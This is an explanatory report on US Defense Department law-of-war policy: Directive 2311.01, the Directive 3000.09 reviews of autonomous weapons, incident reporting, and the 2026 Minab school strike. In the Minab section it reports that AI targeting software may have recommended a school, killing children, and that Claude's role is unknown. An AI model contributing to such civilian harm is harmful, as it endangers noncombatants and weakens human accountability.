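# DoD Directive 2311.01, the US Law of War Program, and autonomous weapons

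## What is the DoD Law of War Program, and how did the 2020 directive change it?

The DoD Law of War Program is the US Department of Defense's (DoD) effort to ensure that its forces follow the law of war. The law of war, also called the law of armed conflict or international humanitarian law, consists of the treaties and customary international law that govern armed conflict. The program covers training, legal advice, the legal review of weapons, the reporting of possible violations and accountability for them. It is governed by DoD Directive 2311.01, which the Deputy Secretary of Defense reissued on 2 July 2020 to replace a 2006 version. The 2020 text includes an express policy that the department review its weapons for consistency with the law of war. It also refers to a separate directive, 3000.09, on autonomous weapon systems, which are weapons that, once activated, can select and engage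 targets without further intervention by an operator.

### What a directive can and cannot do

A DoD directive is a standing internal order that sets policy, assigns responsibilities and delegates authority. The *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), the department's instruction on writing directives, limits them to twelve pages, excludes procedures, and requires approval by the Secretary or Deputy Secretary, except for some office charters. (DoW stands for Department of War, a secondary name the department adopted in September 2025.) A directive binds the department's components: the Secretary's office, the Army, Navy and Air Force departments, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the combatant commands that run US operations in a region or function, the inspector general and the defense agencies. It does not bind the public or the rest of the government, which the department can direct only through the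 Code of Federal Regulations.

The directive is department policy rather than a statute, so a secretary of defense can rewrite or cancel it without asking Congress. The Geneva Conventions and the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the statute under which the armed forces try their own members, bind soldiers regardless of what the directive contains. A change to Directive 2311.01 therefore cannot make a war crime lawful, but it can alter how hard the department works at compliance and how far its policy goes beyond the legal minimum.

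### The five principles

*Reissuance and Implementation of DoD Directive 2311.01, DoD Law of War Program* (Ney, 2020) gave all DoD personnel a short overview of the law of war a month after the directive was reissued. Paul Ney, then the department's General Counsel, based the overview on five principles. Military necessity justifies actions needed to defeat the enemy quickly and efficiently, such as blowing up a bridge that carries enemy tanks to the front. Humanity forbids suffering and destruction that don't serve that purpose, so a soldier may not shoot a wounded enemy who has stopped fighting. Distinction requires forces to separate military targets from civilians and civilian objects, so a gunner may fire on a mortar crew but not on farmers in the next field. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage,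 so forces may not collapse an apartment block full of families even if that is the only way to hit a lone sniper. Honor requires good faith toward the enemy, so troops may hide under camouflage but may not raise a white flag to lure the enemy into an ambush.

None of these principles can be applied as a formula. Two competent commanders could disagree about how many civilian deaths a given target is worth, and the law leaves that to their good-faith judgment based on the information they have. When no specific rule applies, the principles serve as the general guide. Ney recommended them to commanders particularly for novel or complex situations.

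### From My Lai to 2006

The DoD created its Law of War Program through a 1974 directive, in response to public revelations that US troops had killed Vietnamese civilians at My Lai and Song Thang. In *Directive 2311.01 on the Law of War Program (U.S. Dept. Defense)*, VanLandingham (2022) considers that first directive more than symbolic because it linked training, reporting and investigation and made named offices responsible for them.

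A version numbered 5100.77 followed on 10 July 1979. The Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Program* (1998) replaced it under the same number on 9 December 1998. Directive 2311.01E, the Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Program* (2006), came next. It is dated 9 May 2006, although the cover page of the 2020 reissue gives the date as 6 May.

The 2006 directive moved primary staff responsibility for the program from the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, who had held it under the 1998 directive, to the General Counsel, whose office still holds it. It also extended the program to contractors, whom the 1998 text had not named.

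### Who does what

The General Counsel issues the department's legal guidance on the program, settles disagreements over what the law means and monitors the services' training plans. The heads of components must run effective programs to prevent violations and must make legal advisers available to commanders. The secretaries of the military departments provide instructions, train personnel in the depth their duties require and deal with alleged offenders under military law.

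Operations have their own checks. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officer, reviews plans and rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force) for consistency with the law of war. Combatant commanders have legal advisers review all plans and rules of engagement that they and their subordinate commands issue. The commanders must also revisit these documents periodically, particularly after a violation. According to Ney, each service member must comply with the law of war in good faith, refuse clearly illegal orders and report potential violations.

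The 2006 directive applies to contractors through their contracts. Work statements must comply with the department's policy, and firms must run their own programs to prevent law-of-war violations, including training for employees and subcontractors. However, the policy clause refers to contractors "assigned to or accompanying deployed Armed Forces". That wording plainly covers a company whose mechanics service drones at a forward base, but it may not cover one that writes software for the same drones in an office in the United States.

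The DoD Law of War Working Group coordinates law of war initiatives, advises the General Counsel and helps maintain the department's legal manual. The 1998 directive created it with members from the General Counsel's office, the Chairman's legal counsel and the services' uniformed lawyers. The 2006 directive added the civilian general counsels of the military departments. The mix of civilian and uniformed lawyers was contentious enough that Geoffrey Corn, a law professor who had been the Army's special assistant for law-of-war matters, titled a commentary *The balance of civil/military power* (Corn, 2006) in the month the directive came out.

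### The Law of War Manual

For most of the program's life, the department had no single manual that set out its view of the law. Change 1 to the 2006 directive, dated 15 November 2010, ordered the General Counsel to produce one and designated it in advance as "the authoritative statement on the law of war within the Department of Defense". The *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015) appeared almost five years later, and the 2020 directive kept its authoritative status.

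The Manual is authoritative only within the department, where it gives lawyers in all the services a common interpretation of the law. It describes the law and does not issue orders, but its content matters because military lawyers consult it first. The third update, in July 2023, expanded the discussion of how to decide whether something is a lawful target. According to the Department of Defense's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, the new text describes a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. A new section covers the feasible precautions that attackers must take to verify a target.

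Three years after DoD reissued the directive, the Manual's 2023 update still cited the 2006 version in its chapter on implementation, including in the passage on who must report a possible violation. Anyone who relies on that chapter alone will get superseded wording.

### What changed in 2020

The table sets the main clauses side by side. The 1998 text belongs in the comparison because the 2020 text partly returns to it.

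| Clause | 1998 | 2006 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In armed conflict | Comply with the law of war, however anyone characterizes the conflict | Same | Same |
| In other operations | Comply with its "principles and spirit" | Comply with the law of war | Act consistently with its fundamental principles and rules |
| Legal advisers | "Immediately available" at all levels of command | Available at all levels | Available at appropriate levels |
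| Training | Training and dissemination under the Geneva Conventions | Same, and contractors must train their staff | Dissemination and "periodic training" |
| Subject matter of the law | Conduct of hostilities | Conduct of hostilities | Also the resort to force, occupation and neutrality |

The 2020 directive kept the rule for armed conflict, which applies however the conflict is characterized. *Hamdan, Fundamental Fairness, and the Significance of Additional Protocol II* (Corn, 2006) describes how the Bush administration avoided Common Article 3, the provision in all four Geneva Conventions of 1949 that sets a minimum of humane treatment. The administration reasoned that Common Article 3 covers only internal conflicts and that the fight with al Qaeda was international in scope. The Supreme Court rejected this reasoning in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* in June 2006. A rule that applies regardless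 of how a conflict is labeled is meant to spare troops that argument. But the 1998 directive already contained such a rule when the President adopted the narrow reading for al Qaeda detainees in February 2002, and a department policy cannot override a president's decision.

Outside armed conflict, the 2020 text is looser than the 2006 one. The old rule required members to comply with the law of war in "all other military operations", full stop. Corn valued it as a consistent standard for military units, and there is a good argument for that: soldiers who train to one standard do not have to work out which kind of operation they are in before they know how to behave. (Corn presented the rule as a continuation of the earlier version, but the 1998 directive had asked only for the law's "principles and spirit".)

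The case for the 2020 wording is that nobody could obey the old rule literally, because the law of war includes rules on occupied territory and prisoner-of-war camps that do not apply to hurricane relief. The new clause also sets a firmer minimum than "spirit", since it names Common Article 3 and the five principles among the fundamental principles and rules. The loosening would matter in operations between war and relief work, such as a raid on pirates or a single strike that the government does not regard as part of an armed conflict. A commander's lawyer now has to decide which of the detailed rules count as fundamental in those operations, which was not necessary under the 2006 text.

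The clause on legal advisers has become looser with each version. The earlier phrase "all levels of command" literally includes every platoon, and no army assigns a lawyer to each platoon, so the change to "appropriate" may only describe existing practice. But it gives the department discretion it lacked before. A commander who ran an operation without a lawyer available could once have been clearly in breach of policy, but can now argue that the level of command was not an appropriate one for a lawyer.

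The 2020 directive made the wording on training slightly stricter. It tells the military departments to implement "effective" programs to prevent violations, while the 2006 paragraph on those departments said only "programs". Chris Jenks, a law professor who contributed to the revision while at the department, pointed out in *The Efficacy of the U.S. Army's Law of War Training Program* (Articles of War, 2020) that the directive doesn't define "effective" or specify how to measure it. The 2006 text also already required "effective" programs of all component heads, including the service secretaries, so the change is smaller than it looks.

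Jenks's larger complaint was that the Army could count how many soldiers it had trained but could not show that the training prevented violations. The Army taught the basic rules in initial training, had a military lawyer or certified paralegal repeat them every year in units, and taught leaders more in its schools. A 2006 survey of soldiers in Iraq gives some reason for worry. Fewer than half were willing to report a member of their own unit for an ethical violation, 15 percent said they had damaged civilian property, and 6 percent said they had hit or kicked civilians unnecessarily. When the next year's figures were much the same, a division commander ordered a different kind of training, in which unit leaders ran discussions for a brigade halfway through its 15-month deployment. Misconduct fell significantly afterward, and soldiers became more willing to report it. This is weak evidence,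 because it covers only one brigade and other things change over a deployment too, but Jenks knew of nothing comparable for the standard course.

In 2025 the Army made law-of-war training optional, at commanders' discretion. An opinion piece in Military Times (2025) called this dangerous and contrasted it with the directive's requirement for "periodic training". The directive sets no interval, so the Army can argue that it still complies. But training that a junior commander may drop altogether hardly seems periodic for the soldiers in that unit.

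The wider definition of the law probably matters least. Earlier versions defined the law of war as the rules on the conduct of hostilities. Ney's overview adds the law on when states may use force, occupation and relations with neutral countries. The wider definition commits the department on paper to more law, but decisions to go to war are made by officials far senior to the people the program trains.

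VanLandingham, a retired Air Force lieutenant colonel who teaches law, thinks the directive "maintains and improves" the 1974 compliance structure and does more than any other military initiative to put the national commitment to the law of war into practice. She is comparing the directive with the original program, which it does improve on. Compared with the 2006 text, however, it requires less outside armed conflict, less legal advice, and slightly more training.

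### Is the 2020 text still in force?

Directive 2311.01 was still in force in mid-2026, without amendment. The Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, has entries as late as 10 June 2026. It gives the directive's original date and shows no change or related memorandum. The department's *DTM-26-001* (2026), a 9 June memorandum on public statements about casualties, cites the same 2020 text. Department rules require an update or cancellation by July 2030. The policy may have changed in ways the list does not show, because a secretary can also make policy by memorandum outside this system, and the public cannot open those memoranda on the department's website.

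The directive itself has changed less than the policies around it. Rose and Allam (2026) reported in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had gone against senior officers' advice and gutted the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response mission, a separate effort to reduce civilian casualties. The US military had killed hundreds of noncombatants since then, and by August 2026 it seemed that the backlash might bring back part of the mission.

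## How is an autonomous weapon checked against the law of war before it is fielded?

An autonomous weapon normally goes through three checks before US forces field it. In the weapons legal review, a lawyer decides whether the law of war allows the department to acquire the weapon. Directive 5000.01, the department's main order on acquisition, requires this review for every weapon. In the senior review, which Directive 3000.09 requires for certain autonomous weapons, top officials decide whether to develop the weapon and later whether to field it. In testing and evaluation, engineers and troops find out whether the weapon works as its designers intended.

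To see how the checks work together, suppose the Army wants a loitering munition, a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area and then dives onto a target. Its camera sends images to a neural network, which is software trained on thousands of labeled pictures to recognize one model of enemy air-defense launcher. The operator can either select a launcher on a screen or send the munition to a ten-kilometer square to attack any launcher of that model it finds there.

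### The legal review

Under the department's Law of War Manual, the reviewing lawyer asks three questions. Is the weapon's intended use calculated to cause superfluous injury, as with a projectile filled with glass to make wounds harder to treat? Is the weapon inherently indiscriminate, meaning that nobody could use it in a way that respects distinction and proportionality? Does it belong to a class that the law specifically bans, such as biological weapons? If the answer to any of these is yes, the weapon is prohibited. If every answer is no, the lawyer checks whether the law restricts how forces may use that type of weapon, and may recommend training or rules of engagement to go with it.

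The munition would probably pass. Its warhead wounds people the way other small explosives do, and no treaty that binds the United States bans autonomy in weapons. Whether the munition is indiscriminate is a harder question, but it would fail that test only if it had no lawful use. If its network mistook one in three delivery trucks for launchers, it would be dangerous in a town, but a commander could still use it lawfully over empty desert. The lawyer could therefore clear it for purchase and advise keeping it away from towns. Whoever decides where to launch it would then bear much of the legal risk. This is consistent with the Manual, which states that the law of war places duties on people and does not require a weapon to make legal judgments.

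Many other countries must review new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The article requires each party to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and reviews weapons under its own policy, which dates from 1974. A secretary of defense could therefore end the reviews without breaching Article 36, although the bans on particular weapons would still apply.

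### How the directives came to refer to each other

The 2006 version of the law-of-war directive had no weapons-review policy of its own and only referred to other directives on acquisition and procurement. The 2020 version added an explicit policy in paragraph 1.2.d. Paragraph 1.4.a refers to Directive 3000.09, and paragraph 2.6.e makes the heads of components responsible for reviewing weapons.

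The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first version of Directive 3000.09, already required legal reviews under the 2006 law-of-war directive. Its replacement, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), cites the 2020 law-of-war directive. Under that directive and related ones, the General Counsel provides guidance on significant legal issues in weapon autonomy and coordinates on the legal review of any weapon submitted to the senior officials. The revision also replaced "should" with "must" in its wording on legal reviews, which went from "should ensure" consistency with the law to "must address" it.

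The most useful change in 2020 may be that the policy now covers the modification of weapons as well as their acquisition and procurement. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 uses the same three terms. A rifle changes little after the Army buys it, but a contractor could retrain the munition's network every month. Under a rule that covered only purchases, a program manager could have argued that a software update needed no legal review.

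### Which weapons need senior approval

Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons by what the operator selects. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has chosen. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a particular model of tank does not. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that this phrase had never appeared in department policy.

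The munition is semi-autonomous when the operator picks a launcher on the screen, and autonomous when the operator sends it to hunt for any launcher of one model. A weapon with both modes needs the senior review unless an exemption applies.

The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attack, and that fire only at materiel targets such as incoming missiles;
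- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against materiel;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel.

The 2023 revision added the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles. It also dropped a 2012 rule that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not choose new targets after losing contact with its operator. A weapon designed to choose its own targets when the link fails still needs the review, though, because it has an autonomous mode. The munition searches for targets far from any base and defends nothing, so no exemption covers it.

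Directive 3000.09 does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, or systems that are not weapons. Because of the last exclusion, the senior review would not apply if the Army ran the same neural network on a headquarters computer to list likely launchers for an artillery crew. The network would then be a decision-support system, which proposes targets but does not fire.

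Every weapon the directive covers, including those exempt from senior review, must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The directive does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 government paper that calls it "a flexible term" whose meaning can vary with the weapon, the type of warfare and even the function within a weapon. Human judgment covers the broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control. A commander who chooses the area, the time and the type of launcher to attack might meet the standard without seeing the specific launcher that the munition destroys.

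### Approval before development

Three officials must approve the munition before formal development starts: the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the largest programs, formal development starts at a decision point called Milestone B. For others, it starts after the preliminary design review that ends the phase for maturing the technology.

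At this stage the officials verify that the design allows for human judgment, minimizes the probability and consequences of failures, and accounts for risks to people and things other than the target. They also check for adequate test plans, plans to follow the department's ethical principles for AI, and a preliminary legal review.

The munition must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or break off or get further instructions from the operator. If wind carries it out of that area while the enemy is jamming its radio, it can't receive instructions, so the designers have to make it abandon the attack.

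The 2012 version also required approval at both stages, but gave little guidance on how to get it. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security told Breaking Defense (2023) that it "didn't explain how to do the process" and that people did not know whom to approach. The revision names the office that takes requests and creates a working group of policy, technical, testing, legal and military staff. The group supports the three officials and, if a service asks, advises whether a weapon needs the review. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, described the changes as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", but they probably mattered more than that to program offices seeking approval for a weapon.

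### Testing

The munition must then work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Testers might park fuel trucks beside launchers, cover the launchers with nets and set out inflatable decoys. The directive also requires them to look for unexpected behavior, test the munition's resistance to cyberattack and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram its software with new data.

The directive sets no maximum error rate. It defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels" while meeting the mission, and states that this does not mean never firing. It assigns the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

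Test results also give the lawyer evidence for recommending limits on a weapon's use. Suppose the network picks out the right vehicle in 97 of 100 desert trials but only 70 of 100 trials in a mock town. The munition still isn't inherently indiscriminate, but the lawyer can cite these figures in the final legal review to recommend restricting it to open country.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees standards for realistic testing and evaluates the programs under that office's oversight. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request cut the office's proposed budget by two-thirds. The directive requires the services to test whether or not the office oversees a program, so they would still have to test after the cut, but fewer outsiders would be there to check their work.

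### Approval before fielding

Before fielding, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the research under secretary, and the other two officials decide again. This time they need evidence rather than plans. Trials must have shown that operators can exercise judgment and use the munition in line with the law of war. Training must be in place, trained operators must find the controls easy to understand, and someone must be monitoring for changes in the data or surroundings that could cause failures. The officials also verify that the services have completed a full legal review in coordination with the General Counsel.

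Fielding means any operational use, even of a prototype, so the Army couldn't avoid the second approval by calling the munition experimental and using it in a war. Tests and exercises do not count as fielding.

The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 version of the directive expressly excluded the legal review from the waiver, but the 2023 version does not. Its waiver covers the whole section on senior review, including the step at which the officials verify that a legal review exists. The waiver does not affect the services' duty to carry out legal reviews, which comes from a separate paragraph of the 2023 directive and from Directives 2311.01 and 5000.01. A munition fielded under a waiver would still need a lawyer's review, but the three officials would not have to confirm that it had one. The 2023 version also lets any one of four senior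 officials request a waiver, whereas the 2012 version named three officials jointly.

Outsiders can't see how often any of this happens. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) described months of questions to the Pentagon about how it was carrying out the new reviews. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials had not publicly confirmed as of March 2026 whether the United States had developed or was developing lethal autonomous weapons.

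### After the model changes

Say the Army fields the munition, and a year later the contractor retrains its network. Each of the three checks has a different trigger.

| What the retraining does | New testing | New legal review | New senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds pictures of the same launcher in the same terrain | Yes | Arguable | Probably not |
| Prepares the munition for towns, when officials approved it for desert | Yes | Probably | Probably |
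| Adds a different model of launcher | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Adds trucks that carry troops | Yes | Probably | Almost certainly |

Testing has the lowest threshold of the required checks, because any change to the system after initial operational testing must undergo appropriate testing to ensure that it has not degraded critical safety features. The Congressional Research Service reads this requirement as covering changes that result from machine learning. On that reading, the contractor would have to test a retrained network even if no one had changed its code.

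A "modification" requires a legal review, but Directive 3000.09 does not define how large a change must be to count as one. Read literally, the term covers all four kinds of retraining, but a program office under pressure might treat the first kind as routine maintenance.

The senior review has the highest threshold for being repeated. It applies again only if the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from the approved ones, enough to fall outside the original approval. The need for a new review therefore depends partly on how broadly the officials worded that approval. If they approved the munition for "air-defense launchers", the contractor could add a second model without returning to them, but probably not if they named the model. When a new review is due, the modified munition has to pass both stages again.

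Commanders in the field also may not use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption without the officials' specific approval. For example, a unit that bought the munition with only the operator-selected mode could not install the hunting software without that approval.

### What Congress hears

Congress has not written the senior review into law, but it has required the department to report on the review since fiscal year 2024. Section 251 of that year's defense authorization act requires the secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09 and explain the reasons. Section 1066 of the fiscal 2025 act requires a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

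The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the secretary to notify the committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must give the reason, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. It must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The section also added legal reviews to the yearly report. If the Deputy Secretary waived the senior review for the munition, the committees might learn of the waiver only after troops had used the munition, and they have no power under these provisions to stop it.

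### The update ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update to Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. No update appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 version remains the latest that outsiders can read. The department may have missed the deadline or issued the update without publishing it. If the secretary did change the directive, the fiscal 2024 law entitles the defense committees to an explanation.

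The memorandum describes the update only in broad terms. It calls for eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for rigorous testing of AI systems, which must be reliable, controllable and lawful. It does not mention weapons legal reviews or the standard of appropriate human judgment. The update could also change the definitions. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for updating them rather than starting again.

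A new version of Directive 3000.09 could narrow or abolish the senior review, which only that directive requires. The legal review would survive because Directives 5000.01 and 2311.01 also require it.

Congress could protect the senior review by putting it in a statute. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defense bill, finished on 10 June, would do so, as Liang reported. It would also require weapons to keep records of how they selected targets. The House committee's version only instructs the Pentagon to update its directive, which leaves the Pentagon more discretion. In July it was still uncertain whether the Senate language would pass.

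### The counter-drone memo

Defense Secretary Hegseth has been speeding up approvals for counter-drone weapons. In a memo of 28 September 2026, he told reviewing officials to treat delays in counter-drone requests as operational risks, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). The memo targeted safety reviews, radio-frequency permissions and software approvals.

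A corrected version of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, kept the legal review but changed how components submit it. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that they must send completed reviews to the General Counsel's office through the counter-drone task force's legal adviser, rather than through a deputy general counsel as in the earlier version. The correction also deleted a line under which that deputy would help coordinate "a fielding review". Vincent's account does not establish whether the line referred to the senior review under Directive 3000.09, and it describes no change to that directive.

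Even if it did, the effect on counter-drone weapons would be limited, because many of them are exempt from the senior review. An operator-supervised gun that shoots down drones over a staffed base is exempt because it fires at materiel in local defense, and a jammer is exempt because it uses non-kinetic force against materiel. These weapons still need a legal review, and the memo could put pressure on reviewers without changing the rules. Officials must now record a delayed or denied request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. If that applies to legal reviews, a lawyer who asks for another month of test data on a new interceptor will know that the delay will be recorded as a risk, while a hasty approval would not be.

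## What happens if an AI-enabled weapon may have broken the law of war in use?

Under section 4 of the 2020 directive, anyone in a unit who learns of a possible violation must report it, and a commander then decides whether it is a reportable incident. Reports of such incidents go up the chain of command to the Secretary of Defense. These steps are the same for an autonomous munition as for a rifle. The biggest change from 2006 is that commanders now choose what kind of review follows, whereas the older text called for a thorough investigation of every reportable incident.

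### From the first report to the Secretary

The duty to report covers service members, the department's US civilian employees, and contractors assigned to or accompanying its forces. They normally report through their chain of command, but they can also go to the military police, a military lawyer or an inspector general, which helps if the suspect is their own commander. An engineer at the munition maker's US office probably falls outside this duty, even though they might be the first to see in the data that the network picked the wrong vehicle.

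The unit commander or another responsible official then decides whether the incident is reportable. Under the definition in Ney's overview (Department of Defense, 2020), an incident is reportable if that official determines, "based on credible information", that it potentially involves a war crime or another violation of the law of war. Some conduct outside armed conflict also counts. Information is credible if a reasonable commander would think it accurate enough to justify a closer look. The commander does not have to conclude that anyone broke the law. A blurry phone video might pass the test if flight logs put a munition over the same road at the same minute, but a rumor with no place or date probably would not.

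A reportable incident goes to the combatant commander, who reports it to the Secretary. Allegations that the unit commander finds not credible also go up the chain, so that someone further from the events can disagree. The directive also requires a central collection of reports, with updates every six months. In principle, this would let a lawyer at headquarters notice that three different units had reported the same munition hitting the wrong vehicle.

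Practice has lagged behind these rules. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, found that Africa Command's policy still used outdated definitions of a reportable incident, and warned that the command might therefore not know of every allegation. GAO's *DOD Law of War Policies*, the public version of a classified report from December 2023, also found that the department did not have comprehensive records of alleged violations for Africa Command or for Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East. The DoD Inspector General had separately found that Central Command left law-of-war reporting out of its exercises and had not updated its reporting processes. Central Command may have fixed these problems since those reviews, but it also went to war with Iran in 2026.

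### When must commanders investigate?

The Department of Defense's 2006 directive required the authorities who received an initial report to request a formal investigation by military criminal investigators. The 2020 directive instead has commanders hold a review "when warranted" and lets them choose its form.

The case for the old rule is that the commander who decides whether to investigate may have ordered the strike. The Army left its first inquiry into My Lai to the commander of the brigade involved, who reported that about 20 civilians had died by accident. Criminal investigators come from outside the unit and know how to preserve evidence. When the request for them is automatic, a junior officer doesn't have to accuse a superior.

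One argument for the new rule is that the definition covers violations that don't need criminal investigators, such as a prison-camp commandant's failure to post the Geneva Convention in the prisoners' language. Criminal investigators also look for a guilty person, but when a neural network fails, the cause may lie in training images that no one at the scene ever saw. Operators who fear prosecution may stop talking to the engineers who could find that cause. Soldiers might report less if every report led to a criminal investigation, and the 2006 survey in Iraq suggests that many are already reluctant.

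The old rule was not fully automatic, because an incident counted only if there was credible information, and someone had to make that judgment before anyone called the investigators. The 2020 rule probably makes it easier to find out why software failed, but less certain that anyone will investigate.

### A truck mistaken for a launcher

Suppose the Army sends the loitering munition to hunt for launchers in its ten-kilometer square, and the munition destroys a water truck and kills the driver. Under Directive 3000.09, this would be an unintended engagement, a use of force that damages people or objects the operators did not intend to target. The term also covers collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. An unintended engagement does not have to be anyone's fault, and the directive uses the term mainly to set goals for design and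 testing.

A reportable incident requires a potential violation of the law of war. An honest mistake is not a violation if the attackers took feasible precautions and reasonably believed that they were attacking a military target. A machine's error can still be reportable even if nobody intended the harm. The 2020 directive notes that war crimes are generally intentional, but the definition of a reportable incident also covers violations that are not war crimes, and a unit can fail to take feasible precautions without intending to harm civilians.

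| What the commander learns | Reportable incident? | Unintended engagement? |
|---|---|---|
| The crew kept to the approved terrain, and the truck looked much like a launcher | Probably not | Yes |
| The crew launched over a town, against the legal review's advice | Probably | Yes |
| The unit had seen the same error twice that week and kept launching | Almost certainly | Yes |
| The operator recognized the truck as civilian and let the attack go on | Yes, as a possible war crime | Probably not, since the operator accepted the target |

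In the first case, the driver's death may lead only to a civilian-casualty report. If a broken fin had made the munition fall on the truck, the unit might treat it as a mishap and leave it to safety investigators. At least one real case involving AI has been handled as a civilian-casualty matter. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, identified Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, as a victim of strikes for which the US military had used computer vision to help find threats. The department later admitted one civilian casualty in those strikes and said it had contacted the family.

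The commander often can't tell at first which row of the table applies. The munition destroys its own camera when it explodes, and if the enemy was jamming the link, the unit may have no final image. Someone has to pull the logs from previous launches to find out whether the same error had happened earlier in the week. A commander who assumes an honest mistake, and so decides that no review is warranted, may never learn that the same error had already happened twice.

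### The Minab school strike

At about 10:45 a.m. on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) reports at least 157 deaths, most of them children. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports 156, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 182.

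The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a continuing military investigation had found the United States responsible for the Tomahawk cruise missile strike. It also reported that outdated targeting data may have caused the mistake. As of June, according to Airwars, the government had said publicly only that the attack "correlated" with US strikes on a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. In remarks carried by the Iron Mountain Daily News (2026) in July, President Trump said, "I don't think it was us," and added that he had not read the Pentagon's report.

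The findings are not public. Investigators submitted them to Central Command in April, and an official quoted by Egypt Independent attributed the delay since then to the need to examine failures going back years. Lawmakers demanded their release on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) described a plan to withhold the report until after the midterm elections. The elections took place on 3 November, and O'Connor found the report still unreleased on 26 November.

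The AI in question was the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir runs for the Pentagon. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes it as a data-fusion and decision-support program that helped identify priority targets and choose weapons for them. Maven is not an autonomous weapon. A Tomahawk flies to a target that people have given it, so the strike would not have needed the senior review under Directive 3000.09 even if software had suggested every target that day. But the reporting rules in Directive 2311.01 apply to the incident regardless of what mix of software and people produced it.

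Press accounts disagree about how much Maven mattered. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) lists old intelligence, old satellite images, and reliance on AI-assisted targeting among the causes investigators found. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people who worked from outdated information, although public satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. The Decoder reported that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school.

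These accounts can be partly reconciled. If a military database still listed the school as part of the base, Maven could have recommended it without malfunctioning, and a reviewer who checked the recommendation against the same database would have found nothing wrong. Retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final call, but a human with the same bad data and little time could have missed the error. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Teams worked in parallel, so they may have spent longer on each target, but Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the time for review was "exceedingly small".

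Even the suppliers may not know what their software did. Anthropic's language model Claude was embedded in the targeting platform. Stan (2026) reported in June, in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*, that the company's chief executive did not know what role Claude had played.

According to EconoTimes, a UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The directive's threshold for requiring a commander to report is much lower. The public evidence of a school raises doubt about whether the attackers took feasible precautions, so the published accounts seem enough to make Minab a reportable incident even if nobody meant to hit children. Until the Pentagon releases its findings, outsiders cannot tell whether any commander formally treated it as reportable.

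### Lawyers and civilian-harm staff since 2025

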